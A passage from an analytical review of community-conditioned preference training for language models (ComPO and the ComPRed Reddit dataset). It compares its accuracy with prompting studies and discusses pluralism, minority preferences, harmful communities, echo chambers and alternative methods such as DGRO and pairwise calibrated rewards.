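These accuracies can't be compared with the 63% to 66% of Kumar and colleagues' reward models. ComPRed's timing rule removes the advantage of commenting early, but Li and colleagues required only that one comment have more votes, so a model with timing information can use that advantage. The other filters, the subreddits, and the amount of training also differ.

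### How long do the predictions last?

The 84.9% accuracy is for comments from 2022, the same year as the training data. On comments from January 2023, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3%. The conventional reward model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, and that of the one with timing information fell to 68.0%.

Communities' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. The models may have learned topics and jokes from 2022 that help less with new discussions. The data was also collected in January 2023, so some of the newest comments may not yet have received all their votes. Whatever the cause, good results on discussions from the training period can greatly overstate how well a model will do on later ones. Kumar and colleagues chose their test threads at random instead of by date, so their results don't show how well ComPO would do on later discussions.

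### Is the community's name enough for a strong model?

Several studies from 2026 tested how well models do when the prompt includes information about the community. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models a written profile of a community and asked them to pick the comment the community preferred from about four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 40.3%, GPT-4o 38.6% and Grok-4 37.3%. More detailed profiles helped, and raw conversations from the forum helped most. Accuracy was much lower for small communities, which also have the least to gain from a method that needs thousands of votes.

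In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with training. They used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and asked models to separate those in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random unpopular one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Comment only | With the subreddit's name and description | Also with the comment it replies to |
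|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The small fine-tuned models did better without any context than GPT-4o did with full context. With basic prompts, the large models rejected more than 80% of the popular comments. When GPT-4o erred, it often dismissed short, witty or profane comments that their communities had liked.

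ModernBERT, a small text classifier, did best. It scored 0.73 when Goyal and colleagues trained one version on all 15 subreddits together, and averaged 0.74 when they trained a separate version for each. As with ComPO's reward models, training on votes helped a lot, and separating the communities added little. Separate training helped a simpler statistical model more, raising its score from 0.65 to 0.69. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the study did not correct for when they were posted.

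Recognising a popular comment is a different task from writing one. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write comments on COVID-19 news for 207 subreddits. GPT-5 labelled the tone of these comments and of the most upvoted real ones. Adding the subreddit's name to the prompt helped the models reproduce each community's general attitude, but hardly improved their reactions to individual articles. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the name improved the match in tone for 79 communities and worsened it for 85. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved the match for 95 and worsened it for 75. Many of the changes in individual communities may be noise because each had only about ten articles, but overall they show no reliable benefit from the name.

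These studies suggest that naming the community was a poor substitute for training on its votes, at least for the models tested, which are older than the leading models of late 2026. None of them repeats Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the missing baseline. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) comes closer by comparing answers from trained and prompted models. Its method needs no votes, because it treats an answer as preferred if it resembles what the community has accepted in similar discussions, and then applies DPO. Gerard and Volkova report that human annotators, subject experts and model judges consistently preferred the trained models' answers to those of prompted models. This supports training on a community's own discussions but doesn't show how much votes would add.

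## What kind of pluralism does this give, and whom does it leave out?

ComPO is a form of steerable pluralism. A user or developer names a community, and the model gives an answer meant to suit it. This isn't Overton pluralism, because a user who names r/Conservative gets one answer and no account of what r/AskALiberal would prefer. It isn't distributional pluralism either, because ideal DPO training at ComPO's β of 0.1 would turn an 80% majority, like community A's in the earlier example, into near-certainty.

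Wu and Bodhwani also classify ComPO as steerable in the appendix of their survey, which covers 70 works published by October 14, 2026. But they leave it out of their main table, which sorts 29 of those works by whose preferences define success. The table has columns for whole populations, for countries and regions, and for subgroups with a shared social or demographic attribute, and an online community fits none of these. Wu and Bodhwani call the exclusion an operational coding choice, and no second person checked their coding.

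An online community is different from a demographic group. The voters in r/AskWomen chose to take part in that forum, and they may share norms that most women do not. Kumar and colleagues blur this distinction when they present their gender and sexuality domain as a way to study personalisation by demographics, and again when they hire women to stand in for members of r/AskWomen.

A developer could get closer to the other two forms of pluralism by combining ComPO's answers for several forums. Showing the answers side by side would give users a range of views, and mixing them in fixed proportions would imitate a population. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, such a mix estimates public opinion only if the groups divide up a real population and the weights match their sizes. Subreddits overlap, and most people vote in none of them. If every forum had equal weight, an outlook's share of the mix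 would depend on how many forums it has. ComPRed includes r/communism, r/communism101 and r/fullcommunism, so communists would be counted at least three times.

### Has the model moved towards the community?

A community's name can change a model's answers without making them more faithful to the community. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the difference:

Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

H is the distribution of answers that the group's members prefer, P₀ is the model's distribution without the group's name, and P₁ is its distribution with the name. D measures the distance between two distributions. Δ is positive if the name brings the model closer to the group.

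Suppose 70% of a community prefers short answers, and a model that isn't given the community's name gives short answers 50% of the time. With two options, a simple distance is the difference between these shares, here 0.2. If adding the name raises the model's share to 80%, the distance falls to 0.1 and Δ is +0.1. If it raises the share to 100%, the distance grows to 0.3 and Δ is −0.1, because the model has moved in the right direction but exaggerated the community's preference. A small β in DPO makes this overshoot more likely.

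ComPO's random-name test cannot measure Δ. It compares answers written with the right name to answers written with a wrong one, so it has no P₀. It also has no H, because GPT-4 guessed which answer the community would upvote. The test shows that the model responds to the name, but an answer that caricatures a conservative could still beat one written for r/ukpolitics, especially if GPT-4's guesses rely on the same caricature.

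The reward models come closer, because Kumar and colleagues compared their predictions with real votes. If D is the share of pairs a reward model gets wrong, each small gain in accuracy from adding the community's name is a positive Δ. But these gains are in predicting votes, not in writing answers.

A better test would need no new data. Gerard and Volkova check whether their models assign a higher average probability per token to the comment that won the vote. The same check could compare ComPO with plain DPO on ComPRed's held-out pairs, using right and wrong community names. Wu and Bodhwani would also check that the effect persists when the community's description is reworded, and that questions on which groups barely differ get similar answers for each group.

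### Minorities inside a community

Even a model that predicts a forum's votes perfectly can leave out many members' preferences. Imagine a parenting forum with 100 active voters, of whom 70 like blunt advice and 30 like gentle advice. Everyone upvotes only the kind they like, so in each thread a blunt comment gets 70 votes and a gentle one gets 30. ComPRed's rules create a pair, with the blunt comment preferred, only if the blunt comment came later. Otherwise there is no pair, because the later comment has fewer votes. After a thousand threads, every pair favours blunt advice, just as if all 100 voters had agreed. If each voter had supplied separate pairs, 30% would have favoured gentle advice.

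Real voters are less predictable, and different people vote in each thread. But adding up votes and recording only the winner will usually make a forum look more united than it is. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume uniform preferences within each community, because Reddit doesn't release individual votes.

The best reply is that dissenters often have a forum of their own. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that new subreddits often form when part of a community diverges from the rest. ComPRed includes r/liberalgunowners, with 5,262 training pairs, and r/rightwinglgbt, with 1,523. People who feel out of place in a larger forum could give the model one of these names instead. This helps only groups that have set up a forum and voted in it often enough.

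Some evidence suggests that separating people's preferences protects minorities. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of learning personal preferences. One of its datasets, Personal-LLM, has eight simulated users, including one who agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences failed to learn this user's preferences, while training a separate reward model for each user succeeded and a method that combined shared and personal preferences partly succeeded.

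The method most like ComPO, which trained one reward model for all users and put a user's ID before each prompt, did less well. On another dataset, P-SOUPS, it failed to learn the users' preferences, and more training data did not help. ComPO might do better because a subreddit's name carries meaning that a user ID normally lacks. P-SOUPS is also an extreme case, because its creators gave artificial users opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so at least 30% of users dissent from the majority on 98% of pairs. Still, Dong and colleagues used the same model as ComPO, Llama 2 7B, and their result shows that a label before the prompt may not be enough when groups disagree sharply about the same answers.

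### Harmful tastes and false beliefs

A community may like answers that are false or cruel. ComPRed includes 2,684 training pairs from r/DebateAltRight, a forum about a far-right movement that includes white nationalists. That is almost as many as from r/Conservative. Opponents of the movement may vote there too, but their number can't be determined from the vote totals. If a forum's voters reward racist answers, a model that matches their preferences more closely would be more harmful.

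ComPO's training encourages true answers only if voters favour them. In the human evaluation, Kumar and colleagues told annotators to treat factual errors and wrong numbers as minor, and to penalise an answer heavily only if it contradicted itself. That makes sense when the task is to predict upvotes, but it means ComPO's lead over plain DPO isn't evidence of accuracy. Kumar and colleagues warn that harmful material may remain in the data, and leave the safety of personalised models to future work.

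One reason to include such forums is that a model of what their members like could help researchers and moderators, who need an accurate picture of bad norms as well as good ones. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A public assistant could leave out some communities and hold all the others to the same standards of safety and accuracy. Somebody has to set those standards, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report who did so and whether the limits restrict some populations more than others.

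Personalisation can also reduce a model's performance on safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already optimised for both and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that also covers chat quality, fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the "personalization tax".

The large losses came from two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM. Scores stayed largely stable on the third dataset, which contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The five people in it mostly agreed with each other, so personalisation brought little benefit as well as little harm. Dong and colleagues did not test ComPO, and Kumar and colleagues report no similar before-and-after test. The risk is probably greatest when a developer adds community training to a finished assistant, which has more safety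 training to lose.

### Echo chambers

The news example from r/Conservative shows how a tailored answer can narrow what people see. ComPO and plain DPO listed entirely different outlets, and annotators expected the forum to upvote ComPO's list. But the user had asked about accuracy, and popularity in the forum is a poor guide to that. Kumar and colleagues warn that models like theirs could reinforce echo chambers, deepen social divisions and alienate people who disagree with the majority in their own community.

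However, a model without community names isn't neutral. Kumar and colleagues cite studies finding that language models tend to be relatively liberal and to reflect men's voices more than women's, and suggest that community context can correct this for less dominant groups. Steering can also broaden users' views if they control it. A member of r/Conservative could ask what r/AskALiberal would prefer, which a model trained only on pooled preferences cannot show. It is unknown whether people would use this option, and Kumar and colleagues did not study how ComPO's answers affect readers.

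For real deployments, Kumar and colleagues recommend combining balanced presentation of different values, personalisation that users can understand and control, and conditioning on the user. They also recommend telling people how the personalisation works. They do not specify how these parts should fit together. The community's name could, for example, influence tone and detail but not the choice of facts or the range of views on a contested question. Kumar and colleagues also refer readers to work by Hannah Rose Kirk and others on how personalisation should be limited.

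### New communities

ComPO needs votes, and a new forum has few. Kumar and colleagues leave open how much data a community needs and how to serve one that is just starting. The model's existing associations with a new forum's name can fill the gap, but they can also introduce stereotypes.

Dong and colleagues studied this problem with new users who supplied between 30 and 300 preference pairs. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model. Group Preference Optimization, which is trained to infer preferences from a few examples, did far better and came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on about 100,000 pairs from the user. But the users were simulated, and the same method failed on P-SOUPS. A real forum with 50 noisy pairs would be harder.

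### Three other routes

Some of these limits come from ComPO's data and others from its objective. Three later projects each changed one or the other. Gerard and Volkova developed density-guided response optimization (DGRO) for communities without preference pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) changed the answers people choose from and released the Community Alignment dataset. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single reward with several.

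| Approach | What it needs | What it improves on | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGRO | Responses a community has accepted | The need for vote comparisons | Harmful norms and internal minorities |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators and varied answers | Missing options and hidden individual choices | How a model should use the disagreement |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of people who prefer each answer | Lost minorities | Which reward suits which user |

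DGRO converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar responses lie close together. For a new prompt, it finds the 150 most similar past discussions and measures how densely their responses cluster around each candidate answer. DPO then uses the answer in the denser region as the preferred one.

Gerard and Volkova tested the density measure on real votes from seven subreddits. It picked the winning comment 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on votes. The gap was only 2 percentage points in r/AskHistorians but 16 in r/AskSocialScience. The comparison pool included losing comments as well as winners, so the method was measuring how typical a comment was. Typicality predicts many votes, but relying on it disadvantages minorities, whose preferred answers are untypical almost by definition.

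Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to eating disorder support groups and to Russian-language forums about armed conflict. Model judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same communities' text in 54% to 58% of comparisons, a modest gain. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance reflects the people who are active and powerful in a forum and leaves out silent readers and former members. Coordinated groups can also manipulate it, and it does not amount to endorsement or consent. They advise against using DGRO as a general alignment method, and say that small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful communities still need human supervision.

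Zhang and colleagues studied an earlier stage, the selection of answers that people compare. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of the human scores.

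This matters for training because people can only vote for answers they are shown. When four answers were sampled from a model in the usual way, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer. This rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in one go. Fine-tuning on the usual answers barely moved models towards any of the four values, with win rates close to chance. Fine-tuning on the more varied answers raised win rates to about 70–90%, as judged by GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training data.

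ComPRed avoids this problem because people wrote its comments. But it has a related one, because voters can choose only among comments that someone posted in that forum and moderators left up. If dissenters have gone elsewhere, the votes don't show what they would have liked.

The Community Alignment dataset is separate from the survey and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. It records each person's choices, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that Reddit's totals don't show. Collecting this data is expensive, at $28 to $90 an hour for each annotator. Despite the dataset's name, its annotators represent countries and demographic groups, so it contains little about the norms of any particular community.

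Halpern and colleagues start from this kind of disagreement, and their method needs neither annotators' identities nor predefined groups. It learns a collection of reward functions, each leading to its own version of the model. The collection is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the parenting forum, seven out of ten reward functions would score blunt advice higher and three would score gentle advice higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small collection can represent diverse preferences accurately, and their training procedure improved calibration in experiments.

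Wu and Bodhwani classify this method as distributional pluralism. It preserves the size of a minority but does not identify its members, so a user who wants gentle advice still needs a way to reach the right version of the model. Matching each pair separately also does not determine which preferences go together. If a population splits evenly on two questions, it may divide into the same two halves both times, or the two splits may be unrelated, and a calibrated collection could fit either case.

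In principle, a developer could train such a collection for each subreddit, so that users could choose a community without losing the preferences of its minorities. The developer would need to know how many voters preferred one comment to the other, but Reddit's vote totals do not show whether the same people voted on both.
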